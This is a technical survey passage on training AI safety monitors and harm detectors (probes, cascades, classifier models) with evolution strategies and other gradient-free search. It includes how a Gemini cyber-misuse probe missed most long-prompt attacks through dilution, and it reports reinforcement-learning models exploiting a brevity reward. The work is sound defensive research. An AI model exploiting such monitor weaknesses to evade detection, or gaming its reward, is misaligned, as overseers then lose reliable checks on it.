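The thresholds of a two-stage cascade are the smallest set of parameters to train. In such a cascade, a low-compute probe scores every message and passes the uncertain ones to a classifier that uses more compute. Oldfield and colleagues run a similar cascade inside one detector, which adds the next term only while the probability of harm lies between τ and 1 − τ. This rule uses τ both to clear messages and to flag them, although mistakes in the two decisions have different consequences. At τ = 0.1, the first stage flags every message with a probability of at least 0.9. If 0.3% of benign messages reach that level, the FPR is at least 0.3%, however good the later stages are.

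With separate thresholds, the probe clears messages that score below a, flags those above b, and passes the rest to the second classifier, which uses more compute and flags those above c. For any a and b, the remaining false-alarm budget determines c. Developers can therefore try 100 values each of a and b, set c by sorting the benign scores, discard pairs that send too many messages to the second classifier, and keep the pair with the highest TPR. This search takes only 10,000 quick evaluations on cached scores, so ES offers no advantage unless the number of thresholds grows, for instance because each language or input length has its own set.

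| What to search over | Numbers | Cache | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of a linear probe | Thousands | One vector per message, or per token if the detector uses the maximum | ES with fixed σ |
| Mixture of detectors, layer weights | 10 to 50 | One score per detector, per message or token | CMA-ES |
| Cascade thresholds | 2 to 4 | One score per stage | Exhaustive sweep |

### Linear classifiers trained without gradients

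Researchers have long trained linear classifiers directly on counts, mostly the number of errors (the 0–1 loss). In *Algorithms for Direct 0–1 Loss Optimization in Binary Classification*, Nguyen and Sanner (2013) tried several approximate methods, including combinatorial search. These did at least as well as logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) and support vector machines, and clearly better when the data contained outliers. A mislabelled message with an extreme score has a large influence on the weights under cross-entropy, but it adds only one to the error count. Developers with noisy labels therefore have more to gain from a direct search, although removing the bad labels may help just as much.

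Minimising the 0-1 loss exactly takes too much computation for probes. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He, 2023) gives a method whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. With 1,000 examples, it needs roughly a billion operations for two features and a trillion for three.

Coordinate search takes little compute by comparison. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) changes one weight at a time on a random batch, sorts the scores to find the best threshold, and accepts the best change only if it lowers the error on the full data set. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) uses a similar search that tries a step on each of several randomly chosen weights and keeps the one that lowers the error most. Coordinate search suits cached activations well because changing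 weight j by δ changes the score of message i by δ times its j-th activation, so updating all 100,000 scores takes 200,000 operations instead of 819 million. But changing one weight out of 4,096 rarely moves many messages across the threshold, so ties will be common.

*Black-Box Optimization in Machine Learning with Trust Region Based Derivative Free Algorithm* (Ghanbari and Scheinberg, 2017) is the closest precedent for AUC. Its method fits a quadratic function to the AUC values of recently tested weights. It then finds the weights that maximize this function within a limited distance of the current weights, and measures their true AUC. The allowed distance grows if the function predicted the AUC well and shrinks if it didn't. Ghanbari and Scheinberg tested the method on 12 data sets with 2 to 36 features and allowed 100 to 300 measurements of AUC.

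With the same number of measurements, random search scored lower than the quadratic method on 11 of the 12 data sets. The gap was largest on a set with 22 features, where the quadratic method reached an AUC of 0.913 and random search reached 0.618. Ghanbari and Scheinberg also compared their method with surrogate losses, but they left out the numbers for lack of space and said only that the results were competitive.

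Their next paper, *Directly and Efficiently Optimizing Prediction Error and AUC of Linear Classifiers* (Ghanbari and Scheinberg, 2018), reports the AUC of classifiers trained with a pairwise hinge loss, a standard surrogate, on what appear to be the same 12 data sets. The derivative-free method and the surrogate are within half a point of each other on eight of them. On the other four, the derivative-free method is behind on three, by 1.6, 1.2 and 0.7 points, and ahead on one, by 1.1. Across all 12, it averages 0.2 points behind. The papers scaled the data differently, so small gaps mean little, but there is no sign that searching directly on AUC produced better classifiers than the surrogate did. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a review, describes the method as especially effective for objectives such as AUC because gradients are unavailable,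 but that reason is weak when a surrogate with a gradient does about as well.

The 2018 paper itself uses gradient descent. If a linear classifier's scores follow a normal distribution in each class, its expected error and AUC are smooth functions of the class means and covariances, so gradient descent can optimise them. On 19 real data sets, Ghanbari and Scheinberg found that this method was about as accurate as logistic regression on 13, more accurate on four and less accurate on two. The largest gain, from 86.5% to 93.6%, was on a set of 62 tissue samples with 2,000 features, where each test fold had only about 12 samples. The method would probably work less well at a strict FPR budget. A 0.1% budget puts the threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean benign score, and real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

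These comparisons do not rule out a gain at low FPRs, where the metric can differ much more from a surrogate loss, as it did for detectors C and D.

Direct search has also worked for combination weights. *Direct 0-1 Loss Minimization and Margin Maximization with Boosting* (Zhai, Xia and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that builds a strong classifier by adding weak ones, one at a time, in whatever way most reduces the training error. When the error stops falling, the method switches to increasing the margins, which measure how far the examples are from the decision boundary. It consistently outperformed AdaBoost, LogitBoost and two other boosting methods on a range of benchmarks, though part of the gain may come from the margin stage rather than from minimizing the error directly. A detector search could similarly widen the gap between the threshold and the harmful messages just above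 it once TPR stops rising.

### Retrofitting a trained model

In *Evolutionary Retrofitting*, Videau, Zameshina and colleagues (2024) describe a general version of training with gradients and then refining a few numbers on the real metric. Their method, AfterLearnER, uses evolutionary or other gradient-free methods to adjust a small set of a trained model's parameters, optimising a non-differentiable metric on part of the validation data. They recommend choosing parameters that every path from input to output passes through, such as a rescaling of the inputs or outputs. A detector's mixture coefficients and output layer both fit this description.

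Their depth-estimation experiment is the most similar to detection, because its metric counts errors beyond a threshold. A small network estimates the distance to each part of an image, and the metric is how often the estimate is wrong by more than a fixed factor, such as 1.25. They tuned six numbers, a multiplier and an offset for each colour channel of the input, on 300 images. Runs of 50 evaluations consistently improved the network on 500 test images, and the best of several runs sometimes beat a medium-sized version of the network. The "true" distances came from a larger network, so the experiment measured agreement with that network.

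A speech synthesis experiment tuned two constants that the original programmers had set by hand, using word error rate as the metric. The best of eight runs with two evaluations each reduced the error rate from 7.84 to 7.07, while runs of 40 evaluations reduced it only to between 7.74 and 7.80. With two parameters and two evaluations per run, the search that gave the best result was close to random search.

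The results for an output layer were weaker. The search adjusted 35 multipliers on the final layer of an agent that plays the video game Doom, aiming to raise its ratio of kills to deaths. The change on test games ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 4.1% across 16 combinations of game mode and search method, and only one combination made the agent worse. The gains took between about 4,500 and 51,500 evaluations because the score of a single game is very noisy. On code translation, Videau and colleagues used up to 1,000 evaluations to refine 1,024 multipliers between the two halves of a model, and every search method they tried improved on the original.

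All of these comparisons use the original model, without further tuning, as the baseline. The refined model has had extra tuning on extra data, and the same tuning with an ordinary loss might have produced some of the gain. In MetricOpt, fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone gave more than half of the full method's gain, which suggests that this share can be large. A fair test on a detector would also make the search set available for training with the surrogate loss, either as additional training data or for choosing settings.

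Videau and colleagues also offer an argument about overfitting. Suppose each round tests λ copies and keeps only the best. Each round then has λ possible outcomes, so with N evaluations in total the search can end in at most λ^(N/λ) places. If the chance that one fixed model's measured score is off by more than some amount is δ, the chance for the selected model is at most

λ^(N/λ) · δ.

For 1,000 evaluations on 1,000 harmful messages at a fixed threshold, a standard bound for δ limits the error in TPR, with 95% confidence, to 7 points for choosing the best of 1,000 random candidates, 16 points for ten rounds of 100 copies, and 42 points for 500 rounds of two. Few large rounds are therefore safer than many small ones. The check set is a much better guide than these limits, which are very loose and don't extend usefully to ES. ES uses the ranking of all λ copies in a round, which has λ! possible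 outcomes, so the limit for ten rounds of 100 exceeds 100 points.

### Combining ES with gradients

Retrofitting runs gradient training and ES one after the other, but they can also run at the same time. Lenc and colleagues trained a network's weights with gradients while using ES to learn which weights to keep. Deleting weights makes a network smaller and faster, but the choice to keep or delete a weight is all-or-nothing, so it has no gradient.

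At each training step, the method draws several random masks that each set some weights to zero. It scores the network under each mask, and ES raises the probability of keeping the weights that the better-scoring masks kept. Each machine also computes an ordinary gradient for the weights its own mask kept, and the method averages these gradients to update the network.

ES needed far fewer samples to choose which weights to delete than to train the weights. With half of its weights deleted, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.3% accuracy with two masks per step and 88.7% with 200. Training all its weights by ES had taken around 100,000 copies of the network per step to reach similar accuracy. Lenc and colleagues think that the task is easier because such networks already tolerate losing random weights.

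The baseline for the masks was pruning, a well-tuned heuristic that gradually deletes the weights closest to zero. On image classifiers, pruning was more accurate by one to three points in six of nine comparisons, and ES was ahead by less than one point in the other three. On a speech model, pruning was slightly better in all six comparisons. But in the smallest image classifier, with 90% of the weights deleted, the learned masks gave about 80% accuracy, compared with 64% to 71% for random masks that stayed fixed.

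In a detector, gradients could train the probe's weights on cross-entropy while ES chose which layers the probe reads, using TPR at the FPR budget as its fitness. This goes beyond what Lenc and colleagues tested, since their fitness was the network's ordinary smooth objective. With two different objectives, a gradient step may undo what ES has gained, and the best layers may change as the weights do. A small linear probe usually trains in seconds on cached activations, so it is simpler to retrain it from scratch for each choice of layers, as searches over probe architectures do.

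## Training language-model classifiers with billions of weights

Some detectors are whole language models fine-tuned to judge messages, like the output filter in *Constitutional Classifiers*. ES changes weights throughout such a model, so it can't reuse cached activations, and each step takes far more computation than it does for a probe. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation, and since 2025 they have used ES to tune models with up to 32 billion weights.

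### What one step costs

For each message, gradient training runs a forward pass and then a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An epoch, which is one pass through the training data, therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes over the data. An ES step that evaluates 30 candidates on the full data set takes 30 forward passes over the data, or about as much computation as ten epochs of gradient training. Fine-tuning often takes only a few epochs in total.

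In the earlier example, a model with 8 billion weights took about 33 minutes to read 100,000 messages of 500 tokens once. A gradient epoch would take 100 minutes and an ES step nearly 17 hours. A run of 300 ES steps would occupy one accelerator for about 208 days.

Published runs avoid this problem by using little data. Dailey and colleagues used the same 800 Sudoku puzzles for all 500 steps of a run. Accuracy on 800 puzzles is a usable fitness because every puzzle counts equally, but 800 benign messages are too few for TPR at 0.1% FPR, because 0.1% of 800 is less than one false alarm.

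Developers can still score each candidate on far fewer messages, because only the highest-scoring benign messages affect the threshold. Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 messages are benign. A 0.1% limit on false alarms allows 99 of them, so the threshold is the 100th-highest benign score. The developers could score everything with the current model, then use only the 1,000 highest-scoring benign messages and the 1,000 harmful ones for the next 20 steps. A step then takes 20 minutes, so a run of 300 steps takes 100 hours on one accelerator, plus about eight hours for rescoring the full set 15 times. This works only while the candidates resemble the current model. If a candidate gives a high score to a benign message outside the subset, its measured fitness will be too high.

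### Memory and communication

ES needs much less memory than gradient training. Back-propagation stores gradients and the activations from the forward pass, and Adam, the usual optimiser, also stores running averages of past gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* found that training this way took up to 12 times the memory of inference, or six times when training only small add-on modules. On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the paper's method, MeZO, could train a model with 30 billion weights, while back-propagation with Adam was limited to 2.7 billion.

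MeZO saves memory by never storing the noise. It draws the noise from a random number generator with a known seed, adds it to the weights, and measures the objective. It then resets the generator to regenerate the same noise, subtracts it twice to get the original weights minus the noise, and measures the objective again. It regenerates the noise a third time to restore the original weights and a fourth time to apply the update. The same method works for a larger population, with each machine holding one copy of the model and altering it in place.

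Sending seeds also reduces the data that machines exchange, as it did for Salimans and colleagues. In gradient training, machines exchange one number per weight at each step, which is 16 GB for 8 billion weights at two bytes each. With ES, they exchange only 30 seeds and 30 fitness values. Developers can also use these numbers to rebuild the trained model from the original. The record of a 20,000-step MeZO run on a model with 66 billion weights takes up less than 0.1 MB, so developers can keep a record for every version of a detector and compare the versions later.

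These savings can outweigh the extra forward passes. MeZO needed 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for gradient fine-tuning, but it still took about half as many GPU-hours for a 30-billion-weight model, presumably because back-propagation required spreading the model over several GPUs. The advantage is smaller for a classifier with 3 or 8 billion weights, which developers can often fine-tune with gradients on one or two GPUs by training add-on modules.

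### Low-rank noise

Ordinary ES noise also uses GPUs inefficiently. GPUs multiply matrices fastest when they load a weight matrix once and apply it to many inputs. With ordinary noise, every candidate has its own version of each matrix, which the GPU has to load or build separately. If each candidate processes only a few messages, the GPU spends most of its time moving weights.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces EGGROLL, which gives the noise a simpler structure. For a matrix W with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin matrices, A with r columns and m rows, and B with r columns and n rows, and uses the noise

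E = ABᵀ/√r.

With r = 1, A and B are single columns a and b. A candidate's output for an input x is then

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x).

The first term, Wx, uses the same W for every candidate, so the GPU can process the inputs of the whole population together. The second term, the correction, differs between candidates, but for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns it needs only about 8,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for Wx.

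Each candidate's noise is restricted to a low rank r, but the update averages the noise of N candidates, so its rank can be as high as Nr. The paper proves that the updates approach those of ordinary Gaussian ES at a rate of 1/r, and that even r = 1 gives the right direction as the number of weights grows.

For models with billions of weights and large populations, EGGROLL increased training speed about a hundredfold and reached up to 91% of the speed of plain inference. In one run, EGGROLL trained a language model that used only 8-bit integers from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 candidates per step and a batch of 16 pieces of text. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a Transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which is a weak baseline for that architecture.

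EGGROLL would speed up a detector's training by much less than a hundredfold if each candidate had to process 2,000 messages, because those messages contain a million tokens, enough to keep a GPU busy once it has loaded the candidate's weights. EGGROLL doesn't reduce the number of forward passes. At 91% of inference speed, evaluating 30 candidates takes as long as 33 ordinary inference passes over the data.

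EGGROLL could help more with a fixed threshold. TPR and FPR are then plain averages over messages, so each message could go to a different candidate, and a single pass over 2,000 messages would test 2,000 candidates instead of one. Each candidate's fitness would be a single right or wrong decision, so the updates would be very noisy unless the population was enormous, but EGGROLL makes populations of that size practical.

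### Searching over adapters

Another approach is to search over far fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each a trainable product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. In *ESSA*, Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) first trained adapters with gradients on a small labelled data set. They then used singular value decomposition to split the adapter matrices into fixed directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and used CMA-ES to adjust only the strengths.

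This leaves a few thousand numbers to tune, which CMA-ES can handle. A model with 28 layers, four adapters per layer and a rank of 16 has about 3,600 singular values if both thin matrices are counted, and the developers sometimes tuned only the largest 40% of them. Searching over more values did not help, as adapters of rank 4 to 32 learned faster and ended up more accurate than those of rank 64.

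On eight GPUs, ESSA brought a 7-billion-weight model to 80% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in under 25 minutes. The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. It took more than 50 minutes to get close to the same accuracy. The two methods ran on different software, and Korotyshova and colleagues describe only one GRPO configuration, so a better-tuned GRPO might have narrowed the gap.

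They also tested how ESSA's training time changes with more GPUs. Reaching 76% accuracy took about 290 minutes on eight GPUs and just under 80 minutes on 128, a speed-up of only about 3.6 times from 16 times as many GPUs. They call this scaling near-linear, but the larger run used more than four times as many GPU-hours.

Shrinking the search space doesn't reduce the compute needed for each evaluation. Korotyshova and colleagues got their best results with 192 candidates, so a step takes as much compute as 64 gradient epochs on the same examples. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, partly compensates by reducing memory use. ES needs only forward passes, so it can work on a model with 4-bit weights. Storing 32 billion weights takes 16 GB at 4 bits, compared with 64 GB at 16 bits.

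If the detector will run at 4 bits when deployed, quantised search can also measure the TPR of that 4-bit version, including the effect of rounding errors. ESSA resembles the refinement procedure for small detectors because in both, gradients find the useful directions and the search only rescales them.

### Tuning all the weights with 30 candidates

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to tune every weight of models with up to 8 billion weights, with only 30 candidates per step. Until recently, few researchers expected ES to work on all the weights of a large model.

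Their method simplifies the ES loop. It uses separate copies instead of mirrored pairs, z-scores instead of ranks, and a σ of 0.001. Each candidate always gives its most likely answer, so differences in fitness come only from the weights. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The table compares ES with the best of five reinforcement-learning configurations for each model.

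| Model | Accuracy before training | Best reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES was ahead on all seven models, by 0.9 to 16.7 points. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement-learning run. The advantage disappeared on standard maths benchmarks, where their later poster describes ES only as competitive. Cognizant, where several of the researchers work, also reports in its summary *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026) that ES improved models on Sudoku and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles.

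Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give shorter answers, rewarding only brevity. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit this reward unless a penalty kept them close to their starting point, whereas models trained with ES kept giving reasonable answers without the penalty. The researchers think a reward is harder to exploit when many altered versions of a model have to score well on it. This is little protection against a metric that gives a perfect score for flagging everything, since all the altered versions of a detector can do that.

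The fact that ES beat reinforcement learning on Countdown is also weak evidence that it would train classifiers well. In Countdown, the reward arrives only after the model has written a long answer, and it is hard to determine which tokens earned it. A classifier has a label for every training message, so cross-entropy gives an exact gradient without generating any text. ES would have to beat that much stronger baseline while using ten epochs' worth of computation per step.

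### Why so few candidates can be enough

With 30 candidates and 8 billion weights, an ES update is almost at right angles to the true gradient. One explanation for why ES still works, given in Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), is that changing the weights affects the reward in only a small set of directions. The model can drift in the other directions without much effect, and adding weights mostly adds more of these.

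The experiments behind this claim covered three benchmarks and models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Larger populations helped up to about 30 or 40 candidates and then made little difference, regardless of model size. Cognizant reports that under fixed settings, rewards tend to rise, peak and then fall, a pattern that also appears with reinforcement learning. Early steps make progress in the few important directions, but random drift keeps building up after that progress runs out. The best version of a detector is therefore likely to come from the middle of a run.

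The MeZO paper made a similar argument in 2023, proving that training speed can depend on the effective rank of the curvature, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves noticeably, and not on the number of weights. The result relies on adequate pretraining and a suitable prompt, and in preliminary experiments MeZO worked only with prompts. For a classifier, this favours asking the model whether a message is harmful and using the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no". A new output layer with random weights would be a much worse starting point.

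Part of Cognizant's explanation is that at least one of the 30 candidates will probably be an improvement. Dailey and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, since their Sudoku model kept improving when every candidate was worse than it. They explain this with a formula for the expected gain from one step:

gain ≈ α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + σ²·tr(Q²)/2 + σ_ξ²/σ²) − α²·tr(Q)/(2N)

Here g is the slope, α is the step size and N is the number of candidates. Q describes how sharply the reward falls off in each direction, tr(Q) is the sum of these curvatures and tr(Q²) is the sum of their squares. σ_ξ is the noise in each candidate's fitness. The first term is the progress uphill, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the reward lost to sideways movement, and it shrinks as N grows.

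Suppose uphill movement adds 1 point of accuracy per step and sideways movement subtracts 0.2 points with 30 candidates. The net gain is 0.8 points. With 300 candidates, sideways movement subtracts only 0.02 points and the net gain rises to 0.98, so ten times as much computation increases the gain by less than a quarter. With six candidates, sideways movement subtracts a full point and accuracy doesn't improve. When Dailey and colleagues measured real updates at different population sizes, the gain on Sudoku levelled off at about 30 candidates. They calculate that at that size the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill.

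Under both explanations, moving that far sideways is harmless only if tr(Q) is small, which means that nearly all directions are flat. But the number of curved directions can't be tiny. In the same model, the candidates' average score can be at most √(r/2) standard deviations below the current model's score, where r is the effective rank. Late in the Sudoku run, the average was several standard deviations below. If the gap was five, r must have been at least 50.

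The formula also suggests what to change for a noisy metric. The value of σ that gives the largest gain is

σ* = (2σ_ξ² / tr(Q²))^(1/4),

so four times as much noise calls for twice the σ. In this model the noise comes from the jagged way in which a score on a finite data set changes with the weights, and it was visibly worse with 50 Sudoku puzzles than with 800. TPR at a strict FPR depends on a few benign messages, so it is probably noisier still. A larger σ or more benign data would address this directly. More candidates would help only indirectly, by making larger steps safe.

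Much of the evidence that populations of about 30 are enough comes from Cognizant AI Lab and its university partners, and nearly all of it concerns accuracy on reasoning tasks. Training on a strict detection metric might require a larger population.

### Training on accuracy and F1

MeZO provides one of the few direct comparisons between training on a metric and training on cross-entropy with the same gradient-free method. The first four tasks in the table are classification tasks scored by accuracy, using RoBERTa-large (350 million weights). The last is question answering scored by F1, using OPT (13 billion weights).

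| Task | No training | Cross-entropy, gradients | Cross-entropy, MeZO | Accuracy or F1, MeZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment in two classes | 79.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| SST-5, sentiment in five classes | 35.5 | 55.9 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| SNLI, whether one sentence follows from another | 50.2 | 88.7 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| TREC, type of question | 32.0 | 97.3 | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| SQuAD, question answering | 46.2 | 84.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 |

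Training on the metric improved every model, so the mechanism works. But on all five tasks, it produced lower scores on that metric than training with cross-entropy did, by almost 26 points on TREC.

Ties are a likely cause, because MeZO compares only one mirrored pair of model copies per step. With 64 examples, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.95 between the two copies' answers, Cho and Han's formula predicts a tie in about 39% of steps. Cross-entropy losses almost never tie. A population of 30 and a larger batch would waste fewer steps.

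Optimizing the metric directly also had little room to help on these tasks, because a classifier with low cross-entropy usually has high accuracy. Such a classifier can still have a TPR of zero at 1% FPR, as detector D did. The table therefore gives good reason to be wary of noisy objectives, but it is a poor test of direct training on strict metrics such as TPR at 1% FPR.

The later method *FZOO* converged about eight times as fast as MeZO on average. With F1 as the objective, it outperformed MeZO by an average of 5.53%, which is close to the 6.2 points that MeZO lost on SQuAD by switching from cross-entropy to F1. Better optimisation may therefore recover most of that loss, but this would not give F1 an advantage over cross-entropy.

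### Teaching a model to recognise its own right answers

The large-model experiment closest to detection treats a language model as a detector of its own knowledge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) give a model each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and whether the model knows the answer in the other.

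A claim to know is a flag, and a correct answer is a true case. The TPR is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, and the FPR is the share of wrongly answered ones that it claims to know. Type-2 d′, a measure from psychology, combines them:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Cognizant's *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026) points out that a model that claims knowledge at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero, even though its claims may be accurate half of the time. A model that always claims to know can be accurate even more often. Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 96% of the answers and got 93% right, so its claims were accurate 91% of the time, but its d′ was only 0.68.

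ES raised d′ in all five open models that Park and colleagues trained, from between 0.04 and 0.64 to between 0.89 and 1.02. For Qwen2.5 3B, their figures imply a TPR of 23% at an FPR of 15% before training, and 71% at 31% afterwards. The trained model answers yes more often, but that doesn't explain the whole change. If its confidence follows normal curves, its TPR at the original FPR would be about 50%, up from 23%. As a check, Park and colleagues also ranked questions by the probability the model gave to "yes" compared with "no". The AUROC of this ranking rose at all three sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested.

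ES optimised a fitness based on points rather than d′. Each question earned one point for a correct answer and one point if the model's claim about whether it knew the answer matched the outcome. Park and colleagues included the first point because a model rewarded only for accurate claims could earn full reward by answering every question wrongly and saying that it doesn't know. So d′ improved through training on a different non-differentiable objective, which averages over questions and is much less noisy than TPR at a strict FPR.

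The gain is also in the wrong part of the ROC curve for a harm filter, which has to work at a low FPR. Under the same normality assumption, a d′ of 1.02 gives a TPR of only about 10% at 1% FPR. Before training, the 3-billion-weight model's ROC curve stayed low until the FPR approached 20%, which a single d′ value doesn't show.

Their reason for using ES does not apply to most detectors either. They used it because back-propagation can't connect an answer in one conversation to a claim in another, and because the correct claim changes as the model learns. The label on a harmful message stays the same whatever the classifier does, so the classifier can be trained with cross-entropy from the start.

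The generalisation carries over better. Park and colleagues trained only on English trivia questions, but the improvement also appeared on other data sets, in other languages and on invented facts that the model had recently learned. They traced most of it to a sparse set of weights that had changed a lot. ES can therefore teach a large model more than the quirks of its training questions.

### Restoring safety in a reasoning model

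Two further experiments use gradient-free training for safety, but they train the model that writes the answers rather than a detector that checks them. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small model whose reasoning training had made it more willing to help with harmful requests. They used 30 candidates per step and only 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 graded each response from 1 to 5, and the reward was higher for refusing harmful requests and helping with benign ones.

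The method added two things to plain ES: a pull towards the original weights, which limited forgetting, and a safety instruction that accompanied every prompt during training but not during testing. On prompts where every candidate would otherwise fail, the instruction reduces ties by leading some candidates to respond safely. The smooth tie-breaking term serves the same purpose in a detection metric.

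On 200 harmful test prompts with eight responses each, the share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the 95% interval for the reduction was 3.5 to 7.6 points. When ES ran without the pull towards the original weights, the share fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be chance. GRPO reached 15.2%, but it used different training prompts and a different budget, so the comparison doesn't show that ES is the better optimiser. Accuracy on 200 maths problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%.

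The main result comes from a single training run. The same model graded both training and test responses, and Latif and colleagues had already checked earlier versions on the test prompts. ES generated 90,000 responses and GRPO generated 19,200. Their estimated computation was 3.7 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations respectively, but the comparison is incomplete because it leaves out grading, which probably took a lot of computation for ES. Training a classifier on labelled messages would avoid this step because the labels make a grader unnecessary.

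For a detector, the most important omission would be a measure of false alarms. The share of unsafe responses corresponds to a miss rate, which a model can lower by refusing more requests of every kind. The reward discouraged this, but the experiment did not adequately test whether the model refused more harmless requests. In a detection experiment, a lower miss rate would be weak evidence of a better detector if the false-positive rate was not measured.

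Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned but Fragile* that using two-point updates instead of gradients for all of safety training was slow and unstable. Adding a short gradient-free stage after ordinary training worked better. This stage was meant to make the model's refusals survive small disturbances, such as quantisation or random changes to the weights, which can otherwise undo safety training. Gradient-free updates suit this purpose because they improve average performance over altered copies of the model, including any that have stopped refusing.

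Liu and colleagues concentrated the updates on the layers most sensitive to disturbance. They altered one layer at a time, measured how much the safety loss rose, added a similar measure for quantisation, and applied noise only to the highest-scoring layers. The same procedure would work for a fine-tuned classifier, using the fall in TPR at the FPR budget instead of the rise in loss.

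## Searching over architectures, seeds and prompts of AI monitors

Developers can also use a detection metric to choose among finished detectors. They vary the architecture or random seed of a detector trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, or the wording of the prompt for a prompted language model. They then measure every candidate on the true metric and keep the best one. Each trained detector takes a full training run, whereas an ES candidate takes only an evaluation, so the approach suits small probes, which train quickly, and prompts, which need no training. Choosing among 100 detectors also leaves less room for overfitting than searching over thousands of weights.

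### A probe for cyber misuse

The most detailed example is *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026. Its probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They read activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes when it processes a request, taken from a layer halfway through the model. The task is hard because attackers' requests resemble those of security defenders and, to some extent, ordinary coding questions.

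The developers trained the probes on only 3,175 prompts, nearly all of them short. They tested them on different kinds of input, including jailbreaks, conversations with several turns, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To set thresholds and compare probes, they used the weighted error from the earlier section. The published test errors match

E = (50·F + 5·M + 2·H) / 57,

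where F is the average FPR on two sets of ordinary traffic (short and long), M is the average miss rate on five sets of attacks, and H is the average FPR on two sets of harmless security questions. One point of FPR on long ordinary prompts therefore adds 0.44 points to E, as much as 25 points of misses on one of the attack sets.

The baseline was an attention probe, which passes each token's activations through a small neural network and averages the resulting scores, giving more weight to tokens with higher relevance. The probe works on short prompts but missed 88% of attacks on long ones, probably because of dilution. A token's weight is proportional to e^r, where r is its relevance, so a harmful token with a relevance 10 points above all the others gets 96% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000.

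The developers designed two replacements by hand. MultiMax takes the highest token score instead of an average. The other computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A probe can also be trained with windows and then switched to the highest token score for use.

| Classifier | FPR, long ordinary prompts | Misses, long attacks | Test error |
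|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.00% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Windows in training and use | 1.23% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Windows in training, highest token in use | 1.85% | 1.7% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve, early program | 1.11% | 7.8% | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, final program | 1.72% | 4.8% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.17% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

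Among the probes, training on long prompts gave the lowest error but was 22 times as expensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash did even better as a classifier, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe.

### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by evolution. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic test scores the new version, and high-scoring versions become examples for the next rewrite. Unlike ES, it changes code instead of numbers and does not estimate a gradient. The Gemini developers gave it a script for a plain attention probe. AlphaEvolve then produced about 2,500 architectures, and for each one the script trained a probe by gradient descent and measured its errors on validation data.

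The developers ran this search before they had settled on the weights of 50, 5 and 2. Its fitness was the largest of several weighted error rates, with weights of 200 for false alarms on ordinary short prompts, 40 for those on long prompts, 6.7 for those on security questions, and 4 for misses. An FPR of 0.1% on ordinary short prompts therefore counted as much as missing 5% of attacks. (The main text says that the fitness left out long benign prompts, but an appendix gives them the weight of 40.)

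The final program had a test error of 2.53%, one percentage point below the attention probe. Fewer misses on long attacks lowered the error by about 1.5 points, but more false alarms on long ordinary prompts raised it by about half that much. The other test sets together lowered it by the remaining 0.3 points. So the search mostly fixed one weakness, the missed long attacks. It had an advantage there because its fitness score included long attacks, whereas the developers chose the seeds and thresholds of the other probes on short prompts only.

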